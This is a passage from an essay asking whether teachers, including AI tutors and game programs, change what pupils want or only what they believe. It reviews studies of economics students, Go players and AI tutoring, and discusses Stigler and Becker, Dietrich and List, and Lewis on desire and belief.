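None of this shows that economics lessons made anyone less cooperative. To test for an effect of training, Frank and colleagues compared students in the first two years of college with those in the last two, using only the games without promises. Among students outside economics, defection was 54% in the earlier years and 40% in the later ones. Among economics majors, it was 74% and 70%. This could mean that students normally become more cooperative at college and that studying economics prevents it. But the older and younger students were different people, and cooperative students may have dropped economics.

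Frank and colleagues then surveyed two introductory economics classes and an astronomy class about honesty in September and again in December. The questions included whether students would tell a supplier that it had billed them for only nine of the ten computers it sent, and whether they would return a lost envelope containing $100. Students' answers became less honest over the term more often in the economics classes than in the astronomy class. The shift was largest in the class whose lecturer specialised in game theory and heavily emphasised the prisoner's dilemma.

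The astronomy class helps rule out the possibility that a term at college makes everyone more cynical. But the students only predicted what they would do. *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (Conversable Economist, 2024) points out that an economics class could make people more willing to admit selfish motives without changing how they act. Frank and colleagues called their evidence about training "clearly less compelling" than their evidence that economists behave differently.

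Other economists soon disputed the finding. In *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) accepted that economics students look less cooperative in surveys and games, but argued that researchers should observe how the students behave in other settings. According to Frey and Meier (2003), the three concluded that economics students are substantially more cooperative than others. Frey and Meier also quote John Carter and Michael Irons, who concluded from an earlier bargaining experiment that "economists are born, not made".

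### Following the same students through a course

Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, used a difference-in-differences design like the one used to study judges. They compared how students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, including those in four intermediate microeconomics courses, changed over a semester. They chose courses with different content to see whether the version of economics students learned mattered.

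Researchers have measured self-interest with experiments as well as opinion questions. The blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2023) lists a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with another, and a trust game, in which one person sends money and the other decides how much to return. These choices are better evidence than a prediction about a lost envelope, although students may behave differently when no researcher is involved.

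Girardi and colleagues found that studying economics had no discernible effect on students' self-interest or their beliefs about how selfish other people are, whatever the course covered. King's College London's *Does studying economics make you more self-centred?* (2024) reports that the estimated effects on altruism and reciprocity were close to zero, which suggests that the null result was not simply due to a sample too small to detect a change. Students' political opinions hardly changed either, except on immigration.

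The result seriously weakens the claim that economics makes people selfish, but it doesn't contradict everything Frank and colleagues found. Students usually take intermediate microeconomics after an introductory course. If their first lectures on self-interest had already changed them, a second course might add little, and Girardi and colleagues would have missed the change. They also followed students for only one semester, which is short compared with a degree or a career.

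In a laboratory experiment, Ifcher and Zarghamee randomly assigned people to brief economics lessons, which rules out selection. A lesson that included the assumption of self-interest and some strategy moved players' behaviour towards what economic theory predicts in three of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. But people who have just learned how a rational player behaves may treat the game as an exercise, without becoming any more selfish.

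A 2019 presentation by Girardi's team, *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, lists three ways studying economics could have a real effect on students. They might absorb the model of a purely self-interested person, or use it as an excuse for selfish choices they already wanted to make. They might also adjust their values to avoid the discomfort of holding views that conflict with their studies. The second would require a change only in what students feel free to do, not in what they want.

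The studies suggest that selection accounts for much of the difference between economics students and others, and that a semester of economics has little lasting effect on generosity. Two or three weeks of economics changed experienced judges more than a semester changed undergraduates, but the researchers measured different things. A judge can favor efficient use of public money without being selfish, and one who rules against an agency does not keep the money the company saves. The judges also had cases to decide and reputations to build when they got home.

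### Pay, status and colleagues

A profession ties pay and status, which MacIntyre calls external goods, to its standards far more firmly than a hobby does. A young economist who stops caring about efficiency, and says so in her reports, may lose her job, while a member of the Oxford tasting society who goes back to drinking sweet rosé may only be teased. A professional can therefore act on a new goal for years because it brings pay and status, whether or not she would care about it otherwise.

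Life tenure does not rule this out for federal judges, because a district judge can still hope for promotion to a circuit court. Ash and colleagues found that district judges who had taken the course were about 8 percentage points more likely to be promoted than those who hadn't, or about 5 points after allowing for differences in background. The advantage came from Republican presidents, while under Democratic presidents it was about 3 points and could have been chance.

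These figures compare different judges, and the more ambitious ones may have been keener to attend. Republican presidents may also have favoured judges whose rulings they already liked. If the judges knew this, they had a reason other than their economics training to rule against regulators.

The course also introduced judges to new people. Its organisers kept sending them reading material and inviting them to further events. Among Republican-appointed judges, those who attended were about 9 percentage points more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation. Judges who socialise with people who admire economic reasoning have a social reason to use more of it. However, Ash and colleagues found little sign that judges' language or rulings changed as more judges on their court took the course, so working beside trained judges does not seem to have been enough to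 change them.

Laboratory games largely avoid the problem of incentives, because every player faces the same payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, economics majors and other students could earn the same $3 by defecting in secret, and no employer would find out, so the difference between them can't have come from pay or promotion. But the games leave out most features of professional work, and a student who defects for $3 may still be generous as a doctor or a judge.

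A better comparison would be between people in the same profession who have different amounts to gain. If the course changed the rulings of judges who were too old for promotion as much as those of younger judges, ambition could not be the main explanation. Retired judges would be even more useful, because they no longer have a career to protect. Researchers could ask them to decide written cases without publishing their names, and see whether those who had taken the course still ruled against the agencies more often. The judges might still be loyal to old friends or reluctant to contradict their past opinions.

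## What is known about AI systems as teachers

Manne's judges and the economics students learned from lecturers who had their own opinions. For the past decade, the world's best Go players have also been learning from programs that can beat them, and chess players have done so for longer. Their learning is easy to study because professional games are recorded move by move. The records show how their play changed, but not whether they came to want anything new from the game.

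### Chess and Go players who learn from programs

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that people don't know and teach them to four grandmasters. They searched the program's internal calculations for patterns linked to particular choices of move, and discarded those already found in human games. They also trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each idea to check that the idea could be learned from examples.

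The grandmasters first tried puzzles based on these ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles of the same kind. Each grandmaster saw between 36 and 48 puzzles in total, and their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points. There was no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from getting used to the puzzles. There were also very few puzzles. If each stage had a third of them, the smallest gain amounts to one extra correct answer.

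Schut and colleagues measured the grandmasters' skill but not what they wanted. The players called some of the ideas "clever" or "very nice", but a person can admire a move without wanting to play that way. In one position, AlphaZero's move led to a draw, and a grandmaster who had seen it still preferred to keep some winning chances. One remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that an expert can learn from a machine without adopting its standard of a good move.

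The evidence from Go covers far more players. In March 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. One of its moves was so strange that Go players thought the person operating the program might have made a mistake, according to first-hand accounts in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The study used a later program, KataGo, to compare a player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move.

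The quality of professional play had improved little in 66 years but then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before the strong programs appeared, a move that nobody had played before in the same sequence was on average 0.61 points worse than a familiar one on the researchers' index of quality. Afterwards the difference was about 0.09 points.

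Players could have achieved some of this by memorising what the programs did, but they also seem to have learned something more general about Go. Their moves improved even in the 60% of cases where they differed from KataGo's choice, and between moves 21 and 50, when the position is almost always one that no professional has met before.

Professional Go players now choose openings that their teachers would have told them to avoid. *AI Finds A Way* describes how they study the corner sequences of AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, which are now normal in top-level games. Their preferences about moves have changed, but the simplest explanation is that they always wanted to win and now have different beliefs about how to do it. If a stronger program refuted one of the new sequences, a player who used it only to win should drop it. A player who kept using it in friendly games because she enjoyed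 the resulting positions would have acquired a taste for it.

Researchers who study these records sometimes mention motivation in passing. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), which compares 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals with AI play, remarks that AlphaGo's unfamiliar tactics motivated players to study them. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that Go players were enthusiastic about the new style and that publicity around the matches created much new interest in the game. These observations are believable and come from people who know the field, but nobody seems to have systematically asked the players, before and after, what they hoped to get from Go.

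Shin and colleagues quote Lee: "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more." He wanted to study because he had come to doubt what he knew, so this was a new instrumental goal. Lee retired in 2019 and gave the programs' strength as one reason, since even the best human could no longer be the best player. He may still have valued everything he valued before. If he wanted partly to be unbeatable, AlphaGo had made that impossible without changing the internal goods of Go.

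### AI tutors in schools and universities

Unlike a game program, a tutor is designed to help the pupil improve. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports on 7,200 students in 55 classes from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Most of the classes taught applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers helped instructors design AI tools for their own courses, then randomly assigned classes to use the tools immediately or wait a term. Some instructors built tutors that answered a question with another question, and others had students interview characters played by the AI.

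Scores on exams that students took without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% range of 0.06 to 0.59. That gain would move a student in the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. Engagement fell by 0.07 standard deviations and satisfaction with the course by 0.11, but both changes could easily be chance. The trial could also have missed a modest rise in engagement, because the range for that measure runs from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.20.

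The researchers measured engagement by attendance, completed homework or time on the course website, depending on what each class recorded. These measures are weak evidence of what students want, since a student who dreads statistics may do all her homework for the grade. The researchers also asked students how likely they were to recommend the class, which is slightly better evidence. The average answer was 3.72 out of 5. But fewer than half of the students replied, and the survey went only to classes that had used the AI tools, so there is no comparison figure from classes that hadn't.

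The gains from the Python tutor in Taipei came with greater engagement, but Li and colleagues found better exam results without a detectable rise in engagement, so greater engagement may not be necessary for better results. Some of their instructors did try to influence engagement, using AI in six classes to have students reflect on why the course mattered to them personally. A tool like this is aimed at what students care about as well as what they can do. The trial was too small to show whether this tool worked differently from the others.

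A physics experiment at Harvard asked directly about motivation. According to Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues gave 194 students two lessons in consecutive weeks in 2023. One group began with a lesson in class and the other with an AI tutor at home, and then they swapped. In the preliminary results, students scored 4.4 on average after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. They also reported more engagement and more motivation to learn with the AI. (Despite the headline, what roughly doubled was the amount they learned.)

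The students described how a particular lesson made them feel. They may have liked the tutor, or just staying at home and working at their own pace. Since everyone had both kinds of lesson within a fortnight, no group learned only from people. The experiment therefore can't show whether the AI tutor left anyone more interested in physics by the following spring.

Lee (2026), in *Who Benefits, and When?*, followed pupils for longer, but only 23 of them. These third-graders used an adaptive maths platform with games and quests for one semester. Lee tested their maths four times and asked about their interest in the subject three times.

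| | Start | One month | Two months | End of semester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average maths score (out of 100) | 54.2 | 57.3 | 79.5 | 73.3 |
| Average interest in maths (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.60 | not measured | 3.46 |

The children's interest rose in the first month, when their scores had barely changed. By the end of the semester, scores were about 20 points higher than at the start, but interest had lost more than half of its gain and no longer differed significantly from its starting level. If the children had come to enjoy maths because they were getting better at it, as Rawls's Aristotelian Principle would suggest, their interest should have grown later, along with their scores. The early rise looks more like a response to the platform's novelty. However, the study had no comparison class, so interest might have changed in the same way without the platform, and nobody measured it at two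 months, when scores were highest.

Lee's interviews suggest that pupils with similar levels of interest could have had very different reasons for it. A boy called Jake said he liked maths class because he could play games, and that it didn't feel like studying. If Chapman and Gneezy's button gave him the games without the sums, he would probably press it. Rachael had fallen behind in maths before the AI gave her first-grade problems she could solve. She worked her way up to third-grade problems and said she now felt confident. Her new belief in her ability might keep her interested in maths after the games were gone.

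Education researchers distinguish situational interest, which a lively lesson can trigger, from individual interest, which lasts across situations. Jake's enthusiasm seems situational. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* describes an experiment in which explanations from AI chatbots raised sixth-graders' situational interest. This may lead to lasting interest, but a pupil can also feel interested in every lesson and never read about physics at home.

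Other trials have focused on whether pupils learn. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team and the maths platform Eedi, reports on 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message the AI drafted before sending it, and approved 76.4% with almost no changes. These pupils did at least as well as pupils with human tutors on every learning outcome. In a trial of simulated surgery, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, 22 of the 23 medical students who had trained with AI said they would like to learn from both AI and human experts. Their answer is about teachers and doesn't show whether the training made them want to be surgeons.

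### Why help with a task is not teaching

People who ask a chatbot to write an email usually want the email rather than a lesson in writing one. Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, describes four experiments by Yukun Liu, Suqing Wu and colleagues on this kind of help. About 3,500 people did tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task, then did a second alone, while others did both alone. Those who went from using ChatGPT to working alone reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) and a 20% rise in boredom.

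The researchers think people felt less connected to work they did not fully control. Another possibility is that the second task seemed boring only in contrast to the first, and that people had not come to like that kind of work any less. Two tasks are too few to distinguish these explanations, or to show whether the boredom lasted into the following week.

Studies of students have often found the opposite. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which AI increased students' motivation. Both results could hold if people enjoy working with AI and then miss it when they have to work without it. The effect probably also depends on whether the AI does the work or helps the student do it.

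Helping a pupil produce a good email can conflict with teaching her to write one by herself, because she may have to write several bad ones first. Education researchers call this tension the assistance dilemma. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found it in a course on mathematical proof. Students who got earlier access to AI earned higher homework marks while they could use it, but their scores on a midterm without AI did not differ significantly from those of the other students. The same study cites a field experiment in school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, in which pupils who had used an unrestricted chatbot did worse once they lost access to it. Restrictions designed for tutoring reduced the harm.

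A person who only gets help may also miss the practice that could have led her to care about the activity. If MacIntyre's seven-year-old had secretly asked a chess program for every move, she would have won her extra candy and had no reason to notice a smothered mate. Much AI use is like this, and we should not expect it to change people's goals the way lessons do. It may preserve their existing goals, because they get what they want without the experience that might have changed those goals.

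You can't always tell from the tool whether a pupil is getting help or being taught. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports a physics experiment with 121 students, in which some got AI hints and others got recommended answers with explanations. Afterwards they scored lower on self-regulated learning, roughly the ability and habit of managing one's own study, by 0.28 standard deviations with hints and 0.38 with answers, but neither drop was significant at the 5% level. Among the top third of students, the drops were larger (0.48 and 0.97) and both were significant, though that group had only 41 students.

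Surprisingly, hints also seem to have done harm, even though they are an ordinary part of good teaching. A strong student who used to plan her own revision may have stopped caring about planning, which would be a change in what she wants. Or she may have learned that she would always get a hint when she got stuck, and sensibly stopped planning. That would be a new belief about her situation, and she should return to her old habits soon after the hints stop. The experimenters could check by testing her again a month after the hints end.

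AI tools can also teach people how to use help. *HelpCoach* (2026) describes a system that guides people in asking an AI for help while they solve problems. Its users improved by 1.9 points on average on a retention test, compared with 0.3 for people without the coaching. The two groups' ratings of their own self-regulation did not differ. One participant said that with ChatGPT they would just have pasted in the code and pasted back the response. That person seems to have had the same goal with either tool, to finish the exercise, and to have learned more from the one that made copying inconvenient.

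### Recommenders and musical taste

Music recommenders choose what people hear next, though most are not teachers in the strict sense because they set no exercises and aren't meant to improve anyone's skill. In the Bohlen–Pierce experiments, people came to like unfamiliar melodies slightly more just by hearing them. A recommender could provide the same sort of exposure over months to people who never decided to change their taste.

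Yu Liang and Martijn Willemsen have run several studies with a recommender for exploring musical genres, which *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) cites in its work on music discovery. They use nudges, which change how options appear without removing any, for instance by making one genre the default. In a 2022 study, they looked at how nudging affected the genres people explored and the music they preferred over time. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022) also followed listeners over time, to see how the variety of recommendations affected them.

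Exploration is worth tracking separately from listening because a nudge can easily change the first without changing the second. If a recommender puts flamenco at the top of its list, more people will probably play it that day, if only because they don't have to scroll to find it. A listener who has acquired a taste for flamenco should still be playing it weeks after the list returns to normal, and looking for it on services that have never recommended it to her. If she loved the first song she heard, she more likely discovered a taste she already had than acquired a new one.

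Even a successful nudge may change liking very little, and some people may tire of the music, as some of the Bohlen–Pierce listeners did. A recommender that counts plays would have trouble detecting this, because it would record the same plays for someone who loved an evening of flamenco and for someone who left it playing in another room.

### Short-term motivation and lasting goals

None of these results shows that an AI system gave anyone a lasting new terminal goal. The studies of interest or motivation covered two tasks, two lessons or, at most, a semester. The Go records cover several years of learning from programs but contain only moves. Li and colleagues followed students through whole terms, but measured exam results, participation and satisfaction. There is reasonable evidence that AI tutors can improve skills, and mixed evidence about how motivated people feel during or just after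 working with AI. There is almost no evidence about whether pupils go on to want different things.

Researchers already have some of the questions they would need to test whether AI lessons change what pupils want. In *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026), 112 German pupils aged 14 and 15 said before working with an AI whether they wanted to understand the concepts, learn procedures, solve particular problems or finish as soon as possible. *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026) gave 106 pupils a similar choice of eight goals, from explanations of concepts to finished solutions. If researchers asked the same pupils again after a year of AI lessons, they could see whether those who had wanted to finish quickly now wanted to understand. However, some pupils may say they want to understand because it sounds better.

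Evidence of what pupils do when nobody has set them any work would be more convincing. Islam and colleagues collected such evidence in Bangladesh by asking months later whether the children still played chess. Chung and colleagues could ask the students in Taipei whether they had written any Python that week that was not for school, and ask to see it.

AI teachers may change people's goals, although evidence is lacking. If Rawls's Principle is true, it should apply whether the teacher is a program or a person. But if the Oxford novices came to like old wines mainly because of the company, a pupil who learns alone from a screen might change less. One could test this by teaching the same chess course with a coach in some schools and a program in others, leaving the boards at every school, and checking a year later who still plays.

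## Can a teacher change beliefs and leave desires alone?

Anyone who builds an AI chess teacher has to decide how it may change its pupils, probably before anyone has compared its effects with those of a human coach. One cautious rule is that it should change only its pupils' beliefs and leave their desires alone. A human teacher could adopt the same rule.

The rule lets a teacher give a pupil information and train her abilities, but any resulting change in her choices must come entirely through her beliefs, including her beliefs about what she can now do. A ski instructor keeps the rule if he tells a skier that the north slope is quiet before noon and she goes there the next morning for that reason. If she goes because he has got her to enjoy skiing on ice, he has broken the rule, even if she is glad of the change.

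In decision theory, an option's value to a person is the sum of the values she gives its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. A teacher can therefore change the probabilities without changing the values. Suppose the skier gives a quiet slope a value of 10 and a crowded one a value of 2. While she thinks the north slope has a 25% chance of being quiet, that slope is worth 4 to her. Once she learns that the chance is 75%, it is worth 8, and she may leave a slope worth 6 for it even though she likes quiet no more than before.

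A researcher could test this by holding the pupil's beliefs about the options fixed and seeing whether her choice still changes. Before the course, the researcher would describe the options in full, check that the pupil believes the description, and let her choose. After the course, the researcher would repeat the procedure. If the pupil now chooses differently, her beliefs about the options can't be the reason.

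The test works only if the researcher decides which beliefs to hold fixed. Someone who has learned to like coffee also now believes that she will enjoy the next cup, and if the teacher may change that belief, every acquired taste passes the test. A sensible restriction is that the teacher may impart only beliefs that were already true when the lessons began. The sushi eater would have enjoyed raw fish even before her first bite, so a teacher may let her find this out. Teaching the coffee drinker that she enjoys coffee would break the rule, because that became true only after months of drinking it.

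The rule against changing desires leaves one awkward case, a pupil who enjoys something more because she has become better at it. Before her lessons, she didn't get much out of a string quartet, and now she does. But getting a lot out of a quartet seems to be an ability as much as a taste, and the rule allows teachers to train abilities. If most acquired tastes are like this, teachers rarely change what anybody wants.

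### Constant tastes and consumption capital

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argue for something close to this. They propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person. Changes in behaviour would then come from changes in incomes and prices, including shadow prices, which are not market prices.

One of their cases is the economist Alfred Marshall's observation that people who hear more good music tend to develop a stronger taste for it. Stigler and Becker suggest that a listener does not enjoy hours of music as such. She uses those hours, and her skill at listening, to produce something she does enjoy, which they call music appreciation. Slightly simplified, their equations are:

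- Utility: U = U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else she enjoys.
- Appreciation: M = M(t, S), where t is the time she spends on music and S is her music capital, the training and experience that help her appreciate it.
- Music capital: S = h(M₋₁, M₋₂, …, E), where M₋₁ and M₋₂ are her appreciation in the last period and the one before it, and E is her education.

Appreciation rises with both listening time and capital, and an hour of listening produces more appreciation for a listener with more capital. Past appreciation adds to capital, so listening today makes listening tomorrow more rewarding, even though the utility function U never changes.

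For example, suppose a woman has ten free hours a week and her utility is √M + √Z, so that each extra unit of music or of anything else adds a little less than the one before. Appreciation is M = p × t, where p is how much she gets from an hour, and other goods are Z = 10 − t. Her best choice of t is the point at which a little more time would add the same utility whether she spent it on music or on something else:

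√p / (2√t) = 1 / (2√(10 − t))

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives t = 10p / (1 + p). Suppose a course in music appreciation raises p from 1 to 1.5.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Appreciation per hour (p) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Hours of music (t) | 5 | 6 |
| Total appreciation (M) | 5 | 9 |
| Other goods (Z) | 5 | 4 |
| Utility (√M + √Z) | 4.47 | 5 |

A friend who saw only her diary would say that she had grown fonder of music. Stigler and Becker would say that a unit of appreciation used to take her an hour and now takes 40 minutes, so she gets more of it. They call this the shadow price of appreciation. The example leaves out that, in their theory, listening now also builds capital for later. A young listener therefore has a reason to spend more time on music than her present enjoyment would justify.

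Becoming more skilled doesn't always lead a person to spend more time on music. Each hour now produces 50% more appreciation, so the woman could keep her old level of appreciation in less time. Her hours rise only if her appreciation grows by more than 50%, and in the example it grows by 80%. Economists call demand elastic when the quantity people want changes by a larger proportion than the price. Stigler and Becker say that time spent on music is more likely to rise with exposure the more elastic the demand for appreciation is. If the woman's utility were −1/M − 1/Z instead, the same course would cut her hours from 5 to about 4.5, because additional appreciation would lose its value to her more quickly.

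*Cultural capital and demand* (Ateca-Amestoy, 2007) uses a model with logarithmic utility and two periods, youth and adulthood. In the model, people who start with more cultural capital buy fewer cultural goods in youth, because they have less need to invest in appreciation, and more as adults. Over both periods, they can buy less in total than people who started with less capital. A school course that made children better at enjoying the theatre might therefore reduce the number of tickets they buy over their lives without changing their tastes.

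### Why any teacher would pass

If Stigler and Becker are right, the music teacher has left her pupil's desires alone. But so has almost any teacher, because a theorist can attribute any change to a stock of capital. If a man joins a sect and gives it his savings, the theorist can say that he has built up devotional capital, so an hour of prayer now brings him more serenity. Mises Daily's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, a hostile article that borrows the paper's title, complains that Stigler and Becker "define changes in taste out of existence". The complaint is fair, though the article comes from an institute that promotes a rival school of economics.

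Stigler and Becker admit that nobody could directly prove their hypothesis and that it is in one sense "trivial", because it only tells economists to apply their usual logic as widely as possible. They defend it by the predictions it produces, for instance that a tax on a rewarding pastime such as music would mainly reduce how much people consume, while a tax on heroin would mainly take money from addicts. An economist may reasonably prefer a theory that keeps producing predictions like these, but it can't help a teacher find out whether she has changed a pupil's desires, because its answer is the same whatever she has done.

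Their treatment of heroin shows the problem. They suppose that heroin produces euphoria and that each period of euphoria reduces the user's capital, so that later doses produce less. A user with the second utility function, −1/M − 1/Z, where M is euphoria, has 10 units of money to divide between heroin and everything else. She spends 5 on heroin while one unit of it produces one unit of euphoria. When tolerance halves the effect, she spends about 5.9 and gets only 2.9 units of euphoria. Her utility function has not changed, so by their account a teacher who introduced her to heroin and told her truthfully about tolerance would have left her desires alone.

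Stigler and Becker treat advertising similarly. If an advertisement persuades people, correctly or not, that a product does more for them, it lowers the price of what they ultimately want. So even a false advertisement leaves their tastes unchanged. A lying teacher breaks the rule only because it separately requires her to inform her pupils.

The rule can also exclude the heroin teacher only if "desire" is used in a more ordinary sense, in which an addict wants heroin more than she used to. In that sense, the woman who took the music course probably wants music more than she used to, too.

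### Discovering a taste one already had

People can also spend more time on music because they have found out something about themselves. Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette, in *Demand*, a handbook chapter on the economics of the arts, call this learning by consuming and compare it with consumption capital. In both accounts, what a person gets from the arts is the amount she consumes, x, multiplied by her taste for it, s. The accounts differ over how s changes:

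- Consumption capital: s now = s before + r × x before, where r is positive.
- Learning by consuming: s now = the s she expected + a surprise, which averages zero.

With r = 0.1, five hours of music would raise s from 1 to 1.5, as the course did in the example. In learning by consuming, a person has a fixed taste but doesn't know what it is. She might go to a concert expecting an s of 1, enjoy it more than she expected and raise her estimate. Her neighbour might be disappointed and try the opera instead.

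Learning by consuming fits the rule exactly, because it changes only a belief about something that was already true. A teacher who puts on a varied series of concerts and lets pupils find out what they enjoy has changed no desires, even if half the class then buys season tickets.

The two accounts lead to different predictions. If people's expectations are right on average, pleasant and unpleasant surprises should cancel out across a class, whereas consumption capital should raise everyone's taste. The Bohlen–Pierce listeners came to like melodies slightly more on average, which favours consumption capital or mere exposure, though people may also start out expecting too little of music in a strange scale. Among the listeners who got the least pleasure from music, liking rose and then fell, which a positive r cannot produce.

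Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette also used survey data on theatregoers to estimate how taste affects attendance. In the learning model, the effect depends on how strongly people respond to ticket prices. If a 1% rise in price reduces visits by e%, a 1% rise in a person's taste increases her visits by (e − 1)%. For the most experienced theatregoers, e was 1.47, so finding the theatre 10% better than expected should make such a person go nearly 5% more often. Overall, e was not clearly different from 1, and if it were exactly 1, someone who discovered that she loved the theatre would go no more often. A pupil's attendance is therefore a poor guide to what she has learned about her own taste.

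Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette think that both processes may occur, one after the other. A woman might first discover that she likes string quartets and then become better at hearing what is in them. Her teacher would follow the rule against changing desires in the first month and perhaps break it in the second, while teaching the same way throughout.

### Learning to notice

Much of what people learn in these courses is how to notice things, which is neither a plain belief nor a plain desire. A wine student learns to pick out acidity that used to be part of a general impression of the wine. A trained chess player sees a smothered mate coming where a beginner sees a knight and a crowded king. If you had told the wine student on her first day that a wine was high in acid, she would have believed you. But she might not have noticed the acidity as she drank, and it might not have affected which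 bottle she chose.

Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, use almost the same example. Their wine drinker has some information about acidity and oak, but she chooses by whether a wine is red or white, sweet or dry, cheap or expensive instead. Dietrich and List call the features that influence a person's preferences "motivationally salient". When a new feature becomes salient, her preferences can change even though she has learned no new facts.

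In their model, each option has a position on several dimensions, and a person adds up the values she gives to those positions, counting only the salient dimensions:

utility of an option = sum of v(position) over the salient dimensions

Each dimension has its own value function v, which stays fixed. Suppose a drinker gives two wines these values:

| | Softness | Freshness | Total if only softness is salient | Total if both are salient |
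|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oaked wine | 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Sharp wine | 3 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

At first she cares only about softness, so she picks the oaked wine. When she comes to care about freshness too, she picks the sharp one. She still values softness as much as before, and she may always have known which wine was fresher.

Dietrich and List derive this way of adding values from two assumptions. The first is that a person is indifferent between options that match on every salient dimension. The second, which is slightly stronger than they need, is that a newly salient dimension can change her preference between two options only if they differ on it. If at least three dimensions can matter to her, a single set of value functions then accounts for all her preferences, whichever dimensions are salient.

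Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, explain why a defender of the rule often cannot treat a change like the drinker's as ordinary learning. In the standard theory, a person can learn that something is true only if she already gave it some probability, and a novice may never have thought of some qualities of wine. People also tend to retain what they learn, whereas their attention can switch back and forth. The photography experts who chose more emotional adjectives when researchers asked them to concentrate on their feelings may be an example of such a shift in attention. A man fighting an alcohol addiction may likewise stay out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside, although he would learn nothing about wine by going in.

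One could defend the informational account by supposing that people have beliefs about an enormous number of finely described possibilities, but Dietrich and List doubt that anyone's mind works that way.

Treating the change as a new desire is no easier. Dietrich and List offer a second interpretation of their theory, in which a person's fundamental preferences stay the same and her perception changes. A customer who perceives a caffè latte and an Australian flat white as the same drink will be indifferent between them. Once she perceives them as different, the same underlying preference may favour one. This seems to describe some trained tasters well, but Dietrich and List say the choice between the two interpretations is partly "in the eye of the beholder".

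Attention, like consumption capital, could be used to explain any change in preference, since a theorist can always claim that some property has become salient. Dietrich and List reply that their theory makes testable predictions once someone specifies which properties can be salient together, which situations make them salient, or how the person weighs them. For instance, if at most three yes-or-no properties can be salient at once, a person can sort her options into no more than eight levels. One might predict that the Oxford tasters would return to their old ranking if asked to judge each wine only by its softness. If they did not, a shift of attention could not explain the whole change.

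The rule is hard to apply to directing attention, which is a large part of teaching and also a good way to manipulate people. Dietrich and List mention the political scientist William Riker, who argued that a clever politician can win support by drawing attention to a different dimension of an issue, without lying or changing what anyone values. Riker's politician has followed the rule if a shift of attention counts as a change of belief, but if it counts as a change of desire, a wine teacher who says "notice the acidity" may have broken it.

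### Beliefs about what is good

The rule also assumes that beliefs and desires are separate states, a view that philosophers associate with David Hume. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 2009, first published in 1988) defends the Humean thesis that people are moved entirely by desire and do what they believe will serve their desires. On the opposing view, believing that something would be good can be enough to make a person want it. A teacher might then make a pupil want to play chess just by convincing her that it was good.

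Lewis attacked a precise version of the opposing view, in which a rational person desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) sets out the simplest form of his argument, which adds the assumption that finding out that something is true does not change how much a person desires it. Together, the view and the assumption imply that learning she will go to a concert should never change how likely Jane thinks it is that going would be good.

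Ordinary learning can break this requirement. Suppose Jane gives "I will go" and "going would be good" a probability of one half each, and treats them as independent. A reliable friend then tells her that at least one is true. The probability that going would be good rises to two-thirds, but falls back to one half if she next learns that she will go. Since a rational person can learn in this way, Lewis concluded that her desires cannot simply match her beliefs about what is good.

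Other philosophers have looked for the mistake elsewhere. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* rejects Lewis's second assumption. In the decision theory he used, the strength of a desire measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and something a person is already certain of is not news to her. Campbell, in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, claims to refute an essential assumption of the argument using Lewis's own principles. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, describe a way to escape the result if what counts as good depends partly on the person's state of mind. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that how much a rational person desires a thing depends on how good she expects it to be on average. He holds that this is consistent with decision theory and that both sides should accept it.

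These claims are about rational people, and real pupils may not fit them. Callard believed that opera was valuable and still had no wish to travel to hear one. But if Broome is right, "change only beliefs" and "leave desires alone" can conflict. A teacher who persuades a rational pupil that chess is worth years of devotion follows the first instruction but breaks the second. One could restrict teachers to changing beliefs about facts, but then a history teacher could not try to convince a class that slavery was wrong.

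### The rule in four subjects

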